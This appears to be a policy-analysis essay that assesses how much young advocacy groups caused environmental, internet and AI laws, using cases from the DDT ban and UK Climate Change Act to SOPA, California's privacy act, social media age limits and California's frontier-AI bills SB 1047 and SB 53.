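The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began in 1967 and went to court against DDT, then one of the most widely used pesticides in the United States. Five years later, the EPA banned nearly all uses of it. *Acknowledging the Legacy of Bill Ruckelshaus* (Krupp, 2019) describes the ban as the EPA administrator's personal answer to EDF's petition. Fred Krupp was EDF's president when he made this statement, so he had an obvious interest in telling the story this way.

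EDF first asked the government to cancel DDT's registrations in October 1969, according to a 1973 court ruling on vLex. The next month, the Department of Agriculture, which then regulated pesticides, moved against DDT's use on shade trees, tobacco, aquatic areas, and houses and gardens. EDF sued for broader action, and in January 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA, which had taken over pesticide regulation five weeks earlier, to issue cancellation notices for all remaining uses. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the court held that the notices were required because the Secretary of Agriculture had already found "substantial questions" about DDT's safety.

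The notices began a formal inquiry, during which companies could keep selling DDT. Seven months of hearings produced 9,312 pages of transcripts and testimony from 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, then ruled for the manufacturers and against the cancellations, in an opinion the EPA has published. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, banned most uses anyway in June 1972.

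Ruckelshaus said at the time that continued massive use of DDT posed unacceptable risks to the environment and might harm people. In a later interview, *William D. Ruckelshaus* (EPA, 1993), he recalled that the new agency had to show the public it was willing to act, and he listed DDT among the issues that needed immediate attention. He was "absolutely certain" that the EPA would not have existed without public demand.

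The best rival explanation is that DDT was already in decline. Annual use had fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). Insects had become resistant, and farmers had better alternatives. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) adds that four government reports between 1963 and 1969 had recommended phasing DDT out, and that the Department of Agriculture had begun canceling some uses in November 1967. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed the public in 1962, before EDF existed.

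The record supports the view that EDF accelerated the DDT ban. EDF won a court order that made a reluctant government start the process of banning every remaining use, including cotton, which accounted for more than 80 percent of the DDT still in use. But Ruckelshaus had his own reasons to act and might have started the process himself within a year or two. Other environmental groups were also suing over DDT, so one of them might have won a similar order. If farmers would otherwise have used 12 million pounds a year for another five years, the ban prevented the use of 60 million pounds, or about 4 percent of what Americans had used over the previous three decades.

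EDF could do this without a large membership or allies in government because it had lawyers, scientists and a statute that let a court overrule officials, all of which can be available to a five-year-old organization.

### Sulfur trading, 1990

By 1990 EDF was 23 years old and working with the White House on acid rain instead of suing the government. Sulfur dioxide from power plants caused the acid rain. Congress chose a system now known as cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and issues allowances that companies can buy and sell. A plant that can reduce its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare allowances to a plant that can't.

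Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, traces EDF's part in this to Krupp, who became its head at 30. In 1986 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that environmentalists should work with business and use market forces. The article caught the attention of advisers to George H. W. Bush, who had promised in his presidential campaign to act on acid rain. Krupp then joined with the White House and Jim Rogers, an electric company executive, to back emissions trading. Congress adopted it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and emissions fell much further than expected, at a lower cost.

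The journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley, in *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), call EDF the "chief architect" of the acid rain law. This is probably too generous, because Bush's promise made some kind of law likely and the idea of using markets to reduce pollution came from economists. In 1988 the economist Robert Stavins led a bipartisan project on market incentives that involved about 50 experts from universities, government, business and environmental organizations. Bush's staff could have learned about trading from any of them.

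EDF's most plausible effect was on the law's content. Without an environmental organization's support, trading would have been easier to dismiss as a license to pollute, and Congress might instead have told each plant what to install. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence on DDT because it depends on who persuaded whom in private rather than on a court order. White House records showing that Bush's advisers had decided on trading before they spoke to EDF would be strong evidence against it.

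EDF's age probably helped. A new group could have published the same article, but Bush needed support from an organization the public already saw as environmentalist. But age alone was not enough. Skocpol describes EDF as "faltering" when Krupp took over, and many other environmentalists disliked his approach.

### The Big Ask and the UK Climate Change Act, 2008

Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for more than thirty years when two of its staff, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, thought of a climate law in a stairwell conversation in late 2004. Worthington was frustrated that the government could miss its distant targets without consequence. She wanted legally binding carbon budgets, each limiting total emissions over several years. The campaign simplified this to a demand that emissions fall by at least 3 percent every year.

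The fullest account is Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. Childs helped run the campaign, so the account is partly an organization's assessment of its own work, but it contains many details that a skeptic can use.

Friends of the Earth looked for partners in February 2005, but two large conservation groups preferred to wait and Greenpeace rejected the idea. Friends of the Earth closed many of its other campaigns and launched the Big Ask in May 2005 with Radiohead's singer, Thom Yorke, but no partner organizations. Its local groups collected postcards to members of Parliament (MPs) and found that about 200 from one constituency usually persuaded its MP to sign a parliamentary motion for the law. By November 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed.

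Ministers were unenthusiastic at first. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, said there was no need for a law. Her successor, David Miliband, was more interested in giving each person a carbon allowance. Then on September 1, 2006, David Cameron, the leader of the opposition Conservatives, appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be "the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks he had promised legislation.

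When the government confirmed the bill that November, Miliband publicly credited Friends of the Earth with "a big role". A minister has reason to flatter a popular campaign, but his adviser Tony Grayling later said much the same in private. Carter and Jacobs, in their wider study *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, also consider policy entrepreneurs critical. Michael Jacobs had advised the chancellor, Gordon Brown, on the environment, so he knew the government from inside and had little reason to exaggerate outsiders' influence.

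The main rival explanation is party competition. Cameron wanted to change his party's harsh image, and campaigning on the environment suited that aim. Brown and Miliband, both possible future prime ministers, could not leave the issue to him. The Stern report on the economics of climate change and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* also came out in 2006. Friends of the Earth had used similar tactics in earlier campaigns on home energy and road traffic, with much less success, so the tactics alone can't explain the result.

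But party competition does not explain why the parties competed over this particular law. If nobody had offered Cameron a climate bill, he might have chosen a green tax or a renewable energy target instead. The other large environmental groups had all declined to lead a campaign for a climate bill, so the law probably needed both Cameron and Friends of the Earth.

This is the best evidence in the four cases that an organization was decisive. It is harder to estimate how much sooner the law passed because of the campaign. The campaigners initially aimed for a strong law by 2010, which suggests that they would have expected it later without their efforts. A delay could also have been long, because the financial crisis soon pushed climate change down the agenda. Friends of the Earth helped promote a similar bill in Hungary, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election and the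 next government had no interest in it. Austria passed a climate law in 2011, Denmark in 2014 and Sweden in 2017, though Britain's example may have hastened those laws.

The campaign's effect on the law's content was mixed. The government's draft required a 60 percent cut in emissions by 2050, and Friends of the Earth wanted 80 percent. The final act had the higher figure, but only after more than 80 Labour MPs had asked for it and the government's new climate committee had recommended it. Ministers rejected binding annual targets, which Miliband called "silly", and instead adopted five-year budgets, which were closer to Worthington's original idea. By then she had left Friends of the Earth to help the government draft the bill. The independent committee, one of the act's most important features, appeared in Cameron's model bill but not in Friends of the Earth's original two-page draft.

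In a briefing, Friends of the Earth (2025) said that it "led the campaign for" the act. The evidence supports this, and also shows that the organization gave up much of its other work for three years for the campaign.

### The US climate bill that failed, 2010

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) went public in January 2007. It brought together the heads of more than two dozen large companies and several environmental organizations, including the Environmental Defense Fund, to design a national cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases. Although the coalition was new, most of its members were established organizations. Members each paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating a detailed plan, which they released just before Barack Obama took office in January 2009.

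In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on it. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, gave up on passing a climate bill in July 2010 because no version came close to the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets a minority of senators block most bills.

Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blames USCAP's plan, which no longer fitted American politics. USCAP expected business leaders to bring Republican votes, as they had on acid rain. But Republicans had moved sharply to the right, and the conservative Tea Party movement was ready to punish any who compromised. The companies in USCAP could also protect themselves by belonging to business associations that fought the bill, while the environmental groups made one concession after another and had to stand by them.

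Like Teles and Schmitt, she compares this with the campaign for Obama's health care law, but emphasizes organizing rather than luck. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million, much of it on organizing local groups in dozens of states. When Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat in January 2010, those groups kept pressing members of Congress to pass the bill. The climate campaign had more money but spent much of it on vague television advertisements. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

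Eric Pooley, who wrote a book on the campaign and then became a vice president of EDF, disagrees in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argues that USCAP was the main reason the bill passed the House and that nobody expected USCAP to win the Senate on its own. He says the campaigners tried to build public support but had too little time and did it badly. He also thinks Obama could have done much more. An aide to Representative Markey told Pooley that the bill would not have passed the House without the White House. Four switched votes would have defeated it, so the White House and USCAP may both have been necessary.

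Joe Romm, a climate blogger, puts most of the blame on fossil fuel companies and their allies, but he wrote in Grist that the most important avoidable mistake was not using budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate. Democrats used it to finish health reform. In March 2009, Reid told Krupp and Rogers, the same pair who had worked on acid rain, that he might use it for the climate bill, and they talked him out of it. If Romm is right about reconciliation, USCAP's leaders helped defeat their own bill.

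Skocpol replies in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that the bill never had 51 votes. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democratic senators voted to rule out reconciliation, which would have let climate legislation pass with 51 votes. This is strong evidence against Romm's theory, because senators who wanted the bill to pass that way had little reason to rule it out.

An estimate based on stock prices suggests that the Waxman–Markey bill had a real chance of passing. Ashwin Rode and a co-author studied companies that stood to gain or lose from the bill and calculated that lobbying lowered its chances from 55 to 42 percent, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute. The likely winners spent more on lobbying, but the likely losers' spending was more effective. If these figures are roughly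 right, the bill could easily have failed without any lobbying against it, so its failure is only weak evidence that USCAP's plan was bad. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, David Roberts similarly argues that with slightly different luck everyone would have praised the strategy.

USCAP probably helped get the bill through the House, but the bill never became law. Skocpol believes the attempt also left its opponents better organized, so the coalition may have made later climate legislation harder to pass.

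### What the successes had in common

Skocpol's criticism of insider bargaining does not by itself explain why the US climate bill failed and the other campaigns succeeded. Krupp and Rogers also bargained with insiders over acid rain, and that law passed. The Big Ask had the kind of local pressure she recommends, but EDF won its DDT case mainly in court. Her point about the Republican Party fits the cases better. A Republican president wanted an acid rain law, Britain's opposition leader demanded a climate bill, and the DDT ban didn't need a vote in Congress, but no Republican senator would support the US climate bill in 2010.

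The successful proposals were also harder to argue against. Farmers already had substitutes for DDT, the acid rain program applied to power plants, and the UK act set targets without saying who would pay to meet them. Opponents of the US climate bill, by contrast, could tell families that it would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

In each success, an official also had a reason of his own to act. Ruckelshaus had a new agency to establish, Bush had made a promise, and Miliband had a rival to answer. But Obama supported the cap-and-trade effort that failed, so a sympathetic leader was not enough.

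Patterns like these are easy to find by chance in four cases. Suppose a trait has nothing to do with success and is equally likely to be present or absent in any case. The chance that it appears in all three successes and not in the failure is one in 16. A researcher who considers 20 such traits has about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one that fits all four cases.

The four cases are also famous, three of them because they succeeded. EDF took part in three of the four, so they are not really independent. Only the DDT ban shows a new organization getting a rule changed largely by its own efforts. Public concern about the environment was rising fast at the time, and the agency in charge was even newer than EDF.

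## Case histories from privacy, copyright and child-safety rules online

Internet policy has more examples of new organizations than environmental policy does. Groups less than ten years old campaigned for a privacy law in California, a children's design code in Britain and a minimum age for social media in Australia, and against two copyright bills in Congress. Each campaign got what it wanted, at least at first, but the evidence that the groups caused these results is much stronger for some campaigns than for others.

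### The California Consumer Privacy Act, 2018

Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures, about 366,000 in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, financed a campaign to do this. His group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, proposed to let people find out what personal information businesses collected about them and stop businesses from selling it. The opponents included Comcast, AT&T, Amazon and Google, according to IIABCal's *Legislative Update* (2018), a newsletter for insurance agents.

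The group collected enough signatures, but it could still withdraw the measure until June 28, when the state settled what would be on the November ballot. Legislators made a deal with it in the final week:

- On June 21, they rewrote AB 375, which BakerHostetler's *California Legislative Effort to Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) calls a "previously dead" bill, as an alternative to the initiative.
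- On June 25, the state certified the initiative for the ballot, and legislators amended AB 375 again.
- On June 28, the legislature passed AB 375 a few hours before the deadline, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it. The group then withdrew its measure, as the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) confirms.

On the day of the deadline, McMeley and Mushahwar (2018) reported in *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* that the initiative would stay on the ballot unless the bill became law by that night. One legislator called this a "Hobbesian" choice, presumably meaning a Hobson's choice.

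Legislators had a good reason to accept. California's constitution stops them from amending a voter-approved law unless the law allows it or voters agree, but they could amend AB 375 at any time, including before it took effect in 2020. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* suggests that this was a big part of the bill's appeal, so even a legislator who disliked both versions could vote for it. The threat was also credible, because Mactaggart said his side was "content either way".

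The law's passage in the week of the deadline is unusually strong evidence that the initiative caused it. Suppose a law like this had a 20 percent chance of passing in any given year without the initiative, or about half a percent in each of roughly 40 weeks in session. If the initiative was decisive, the chance of passage in the week of the deadline might be 50 percent, or 100 times as high. By Bayes' theorem, passage in that week would raise the probability that the initiative was decisive from, say, 20 percent to 96 percent.

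The main rival explanation is that privacy was already in the news. In March 2018, journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the European Union's new privacy regulation took effect in May. These events might well have led to a California law within a few years. But they don't explain why legislators revived a dead bill and passed it in a week, or the bill's contents, since AB 375 had previously covered only broadband providers, according to JD Supra.

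IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* concludes that California's privacy law "never would have passed" without Mactaggart and two friends. "Never" is probably too strong, because other states have since adopted privacy laws, although they were partly following California. The evidence supports the claim that the three substantially sped up the law's passage and had a large effect on its content.

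The group got less than it had asked for. Consumer Watchdog, an older organization that had been ready to campaign for the initiative, supported AB 375 but admitted that the bill did not do everything the initiative would have done. Legislators agreed on the first amendments within about two months. In 2020, Mactaggart returned to the ballot with a second initiative, which 56 percent of voters approved. It created an agency to enforce the privacy rules and made them harder to weaken, so his campaign probably also helped the law last.

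Few new organizations could do the same, because only about half the states allow ballot initiatives, the federal government doesn't, and collecting signatures can cost millions of dollars.

### SOPA and PIPA, 2012

In 2011, members of Congress introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House to act against websites that offered pirated films and music. Hollywood, the record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported both bills. Opponents called them censorship and warned that they would damage the system that directs users to websites. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites went dark in protest, and several million people called or emailed Congress. Both chambers shelved the bills within days.

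Two new advocacy groups often get credit for this: Demand Progress, which began in 2010, and Fight for the Future, which began in 2011 and later helped organize the net neutrality comments. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) provide the best evidence on the groups' role in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*. They searched for online stories that named the bills or an earlier version from 2010, then followed the links in those stories to find more, collecting 9,757 in all. They then counted the links to each site, assuming that people link to what they consider important.

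| Site | What it was | Links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Techdirt | Technology news site | 337 |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Advocacy group founded in 1990 | 315 |
| Reddit | Discussion site | 281 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia | 275 |
| American Censorship | Campaign site set up in 2011 by several groups | 192 |
| Fight for the Future | Advocacy group founded in 2011 | 83 |
| Google | Search company | 64 |
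| Public Knowledge | Advocacy group founded in 2001 | 54 |

By this measure, the two young groups look less important than the large websites and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Demand Progress is not among the top 30. But the founders of both groups helped create the website American Censorship, whose home page attracted more links than any other page in the debate, including Wikipedia's article on SOPA. Older groups also worked on the site, so the young groups cannot take all the credit for those links.

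Links are also a rough measure of influence. Benkler and colleagues did not count readers, so Google ranks low even though its home page directed visitors to a petition on the day of the protest. They also left out email, Facebook, Twitter and private meetings. Those omissions probably make Demand Progress look less influential than it was, because it specialized in petitions and collected more than 300,000 signatures.

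For more than a year, the opposition was mainly technology journalists, a few advocacy groups and Senator Ron Wyden, who blocked PIPA's predecessor in November 2010 and PIPA itself in May 2011. Without him, Congress might have passed a law before Fight for the Future existed. On November 16, 2011, the young groups and their allies held American Censorship Day, when websites "censored" their own pages and directed visitors to contact their representatives. Benkler and colleagues consider it the model for the January blackout. Reddit's announcement that it would join the blackout linked to the campaign sites.

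But users of the large websites also organized themselves. One Reddit user started a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that registers web addresses, and Go Daddy dropped its support for SOPA the next day. More than 2,000 people took part in Wikipedia's decision to go dark. The Italian Wikipedia had already shut down for a few days in October 2011 to protest an Italian bill, so Wikipedians might have thought of a blackout without American Censorship Day.

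Before the January protest, 80 members of Congress publicly supported the bills and 31 opposed them. A day after it, 65 supported them and 101 opposed them. The number of supporters fell by only 15, so most of the 70 additional opponents had probably not taken a position before. This is strong evidence that the protest blocked the bills, although they were already in trouble. The White House had said four days before the protest that it did not support them.

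The evidence about the young groups is weaker. Benkler and colleagues write that nobody can clearly establish how much the early campaigners mattered, but they think the campaigners' persistence is partly why the large sites joined. Benkler had long argued that the internet would let more people take part in politics, which may have made him receptive to this explanation. He and his colleagues acknowledge that conditions were unusually favorable, because the people who cared most were good at using the internet and Congress offers many ways to stop a bill. Fight for the Future and Demand Progress probably made the protest bigger and better organized, but it is unclear whether the bills would have passed without them.

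### The children's design code in Britain and California

The 5Rights Foundation grew out of a campaign that Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, began in the mid-2010s. In 2017, Parliament was considering a data protection bill to align British law with new European rules. Kidron proposed an amendment requiring the privacy regulator to write a code for online services that children were likely to use. Members of several parties supported it, and the government accepted it. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. Under the code, companies should, for example, give children the most private settings by default.

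The data protection bill was going to pass anyway, so the campaign could plausibly have affected only its content. The European rules already said that children deserve special protection, and established children's charities wanted more of it, so another legislator might have proposed something similar. Still, Kidron's amendment clearly links the campaign to the law. The organization's influence is harder to separate from its founder's, since 5Rights became a charity only in 2018. Very few new groups have a founder who can amend a bill herself.

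In the summer before the deadline, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, and YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s. Both companies also made these changes in other countries. Politicians elsewhere were also pressing them, but the timing suggests that the code influenced them.

In 2022, California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Legislators took its name and main ideas from the British code and wrote in the act that businesses could look to Britain for guidance. The bill's two sponsors were 5Rights and Common Sense Media, a San Francisco nonprofit that was then 19 years old. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps to draft it.

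The borrowing shows where the design came from, but California might have passed a different child-safety law without it, perhaps one backed by Common Sense Media. Kaye (2024) recounts for Reuters that Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released internal emails in 2021 showing that the company knew about social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. The state senate passed the design code 33 to 0, so legislators did not need much persuading. They have kept passing such laws, and in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed about a dozen, including one against addictive features for under-16s, according to *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026). 5Rights therefore probably had more effect on the content of California's 2022 law than on whether the state regulated at all.

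NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the law in court in December 2022, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. A federal district court blocked the entire law in September 2023. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit appeals court kept the block only on provisions that, in the words of the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, "deputized private actors to censor". The district court blocked the law again in March 2025, and California appealed again.

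The Ninth Circuit ruled partly for each side in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith issued on March 12. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice had not shown enough to block the definition of which services the law covers or the rule on estimating users' ages. But the court agreed that the law was probably unconstitutionally vague in its limits on using children's data and its ban on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make.

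Reuters (2026) reported that the court "threw out most of an injunction", while NetChoice says that five of the six provisions it challenged are still blocked. Both accounts can be right, because the injunction covered the whole law, including parts that NetChoice had not challenged separately.

The case then went back to the district court. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement after the previous appeal, so the law could go unenforced for some time yet. Ariel Fox Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, was more optimistic two months later, but she advises Common Sense Media and had filed a brief supporting the law.

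The law was due to take effect in July 2024. If 5Rights' impact were measured as the acceleration estimates do, by the extra years a rule was in force, California would have added nothing by March 2026. Other states, including Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont, have passed similar codes, and Holland & Knight writes that some of the terms in the ruling also appear in other states' laws. One court decision about a shared phrase could endanger several of these laws at once, so they aren't independent successes.

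### Australia's minimum age of 16

Michael Wipfli, a Sydney radio presenter, and Rob Galluzzo, who runs a production company, started 36 Months in May 2024. They wanted to raise the minimum age for social media from 13 to 16, according to Mi3's *36 Months*. That November, Australia's parliament passed a law setting the minimum age at 16. Since December 2025, large platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age*.

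The founders claimed much of the credit. "We were able to do it within six months," Galluzzo told the advertising site LBB. The campaign's Clio Awards entry lists 138,000 petition signatures and "political back-channeling".

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also thanked 36 Months, but his thanks seem to have depended on who was hosting him. He praised the group on Wipfli's own breakfast show, according to radioinfo's *PM thanks Wippa for contribution towards new legislation*. In *Blocking social media to the kids will save us all*, a newspaper article published the day after he announced the plan, he credited parents, that newspaper's "strong campaign" and South Australia's government. In a speech in PM Transcripts, he acknowledged both 36 Months and the newspapers.

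Kaye's history of the law, written the day after it passed, does not mention 36 Months. It starts with Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife had read *The Anxious Generation*, a 2024 bestseller by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and told him to do something about it. In May, Malinauskas asked Robert French, a former High Court judge, to study a state age limit. The same month, Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, the country's largest newspaper publisher, began a campaign called "Let Them Be Kids" to ban under-16s from social media. In September, Malinauskas proposed a ban for under-14s, and the next day Albanese promised a national law by the end of the year.

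The story about the book comes from Malinauskas, who repeated it in CBS News' *Australia's new social media ban for kids started with a mom*, and it flatters him. The sequence of events in September is better evidence that he influenced the national policy. But one day is too short to develop such a policy, so Albanese's government had probably been considering one already. The earlier campaigns may have contributed to that, as may the opposition, which had been calling for age limits since the spring.

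The strongest argument that 36 Months shaped the law is the age limit. South Australia proposed 14, with parental permission for slightly older children, while the national law set 16 and gave parents no say. However, News Corp and Haidt had also called for 16. Mediaweek's *Wippa and Galluzzo say 36 Months ‘is not an attack’* reports that News Corp supported 36 Months, so the two campaigns were not really separate. French recommended other important features of the law, such as making the limit national and putting the responsibility on platforms.

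Without the 36 Months campaign, Albanese would still have been under pressure from a premier, a newspaper chain and a bestselling book. He also faced an election in early 2025, and 61 percent of Australians already supported a ban before he announced one. The campaign may have made a minimum age of 16 slightly more likely than 14, or helped the government move a little faster, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

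The law has not yet kept many children off social media. More than 80 percent of under-16s still used their accounts in the law's first few months, according to Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*.

### The countries that followed

By October 2026, more than 60 countries were formally exploring age limits, 11 had passed or implemented them nationally, and seven had bans in operation, according to Perrino. Other counts differ, partly because the rules vary so much:

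| Place | Measure | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Accounts of under-16s linked to their parents' | In force since March |
| Britain | Ban for under-16s, on Australia's model | Announced in June |
| Malaysia | Ban for under-16s, with government ID checks | Postponed from June to January 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | Ban for under-15s | Announced in August, to start in about a year |
| European Union | Ban for under-13s, supervised access until 15 | Proposed in September |

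France was also close to a ban for under-15s in July, when members of its two chambers agreed on a text, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Countries move to tighten social media rules for children*. Not all of these places were copying Australia. China has restricted minors' access since 2019, and Kaye notes that France and Florida legislated age limits before Australia did.

The British government said it would follow Australia's model. Xinhua's *British PM announces full ban on social media for under-16s* (2026) describes growing pressure from "parents, campaigners and lawmakers" without naming a group. Perrino begins his account of the worldwide trend with Haidt's proposal and Australia's law. 36 Months wrote in its victory statement that similar campaigns were building in New Zealand, Britain and Japan, but the statement isn't evidence that those campaigns changed any government's mind.

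36 Months may also deserve some indirect credit for laws abroad if it affected Australia's. If there is a 5 percent chance that the campaign was decisive in Australia, and four other countries would not have acted without Australia's example, its expected effect abroad is a fifth of one national law. That is a lot for a small campaign, but every number in the estimate is a guess.

### How clearly each route shows causation

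The four campaigns used different routes, and each leaves a different gap in the evidence.

| Route | What the evidence can show | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot measure | Legislators acted on the group's terms and by its deadline | Whether a similar law would have passed later |
| Blocking a bill | Legislators changed position after a protest | Which of the many protesters mattered |
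| Drafting | The group's ideas are in the law | Whether someone else would have supplied a similar text |
| Public campaign | Officials did what the group asked | Whether they would have done it anyway |

The ballot measure gives the clearest evidence because only Mactaggart's side could withdraw it. Another member of the Lords could have proposed Kidron's amendment, and other groups could have organized websites or collected signatures from parents. When a new organization claims credit for a law, it helps to ask what it could give officials that they couldn't get elsewhere.

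An effect that is easy to trace isn't necessarily large. A public campaign might change what millions of parents expect from their government and leave almost no evidence that it did. If donors fund only the groups that can show their influence, they will favor ballot measures and lawsuits over campaigns that could achieve more.

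## New organizations and AI regulation since 2019

Most organizations that work on AI policy are less than ten years old, so AI laws are a good place to look for the influence of new groups. New groups campaigned for the laws in California, New York and Illinois that now regulate companies building "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems. These groups competed for influence with a governor's expert panel, two ambitious legislators and some of the world's richest companies.

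### SB 1047, the bill that failed

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than $100 million and more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state Senate Judiciary Committee listed three sponsoring organizations: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The first two were founded since 2020, and the third belongs to a national group founded in 2016.

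People on both sides say these groups largely wrote the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which relies on anonymous supporters, says the bill owes "much of its specifics" to the sponsors. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, claims that the Center for AI Safety drafted it "in all but name". Both sides had a motive to exaggerate, since supporters wanted credit and opponents wanted the bill to look like the work of a fringe. But they probably would not agree if the groups had done little.

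It is less clear that the groups got Wiener interested in the first place. He attended discussions of AI in San Francisco in 2023, and an acquaintance of the supporters had explained the risks to him in his office. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, said the center set up its lobbying arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener".

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. They argued that California should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Anthropic, another AI company, became more favorable after legislators made changes it had asked for. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9. Californians favored it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

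Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten dismisses this objection and blames wealthy donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote. That is possible, but the only evidence is that Conway reportedly lobbied against the bill and that Newsom owed him favors.

### How SB 53 became law

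After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of academics for a better approach. The panel gave him its recommendations on June 17, 2025, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53, which until then had covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The bill's sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an even newer group.

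Encode AI (2025) announced that the new text "would codify" the panel's recommendations. This credited the panel with the ideas, but it was also tactically useful, because Newsom would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice.

The bill became weaker over the summer. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual outside audits from 2030, citing the panel. The audits were not in the text that the groups had just celebrated. By September they had disappeared, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed many other changes made to satisfy opponents:

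- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The strictest duties applied to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million.
- Companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, and instead sent the state confidential summaries.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covered.

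Developers still had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

CalCompute is the provision that most clearly came from one of the groups. Astral Codex Ten credits Economic Security California Action with the idea, which was in SB 1047 and was added to SB 53 before the panel reported. But CalCompute can't operate unless the legislature funds it, and SB 53 guarantees little more than a plan for it by January 2027.

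### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The main differences between SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed, were that SB 53 required much less of companies, Newsom's own panel had endorsed its approach, and fewer large companies fought it. Public opinion can't explain the different outcomes, because the public supported regulation both times. Wiener and the sponsoring groups can't either, because he and most of the groups worked on both bills. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have made the bill easier to sign, but it is a poor explanation of where the bill came from, since the committee's July summary of supporters doesn't mention the company.

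The panel is the best rival explanation for the law, but Newsom might never have convened it if SB 1047 had not reached his desk. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that SB 1047 depended on the new groups, an 80 percent chance that the panel depended on SB 1047, and a 70 percent chance that a 2025 law depended on the panel. The chance that the groups were decisive by this route is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

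These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a failed bill can account for much of a group's effect. An evaluator who looked only at 2025 would miss the bill's contribution.

Wiener may also have helped cause both bills. He had a record of unusual legislation and might have found other drafters. Without him, the groups would have needed another legislator willing to fight the state's largest industry twice.

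### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act seems to have mattered more than the groups. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work for the software company Palantir. He told Transformer that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not kept promises they made to the White House in 2023 (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). He sent the leading companies two drafts before he introduced it.

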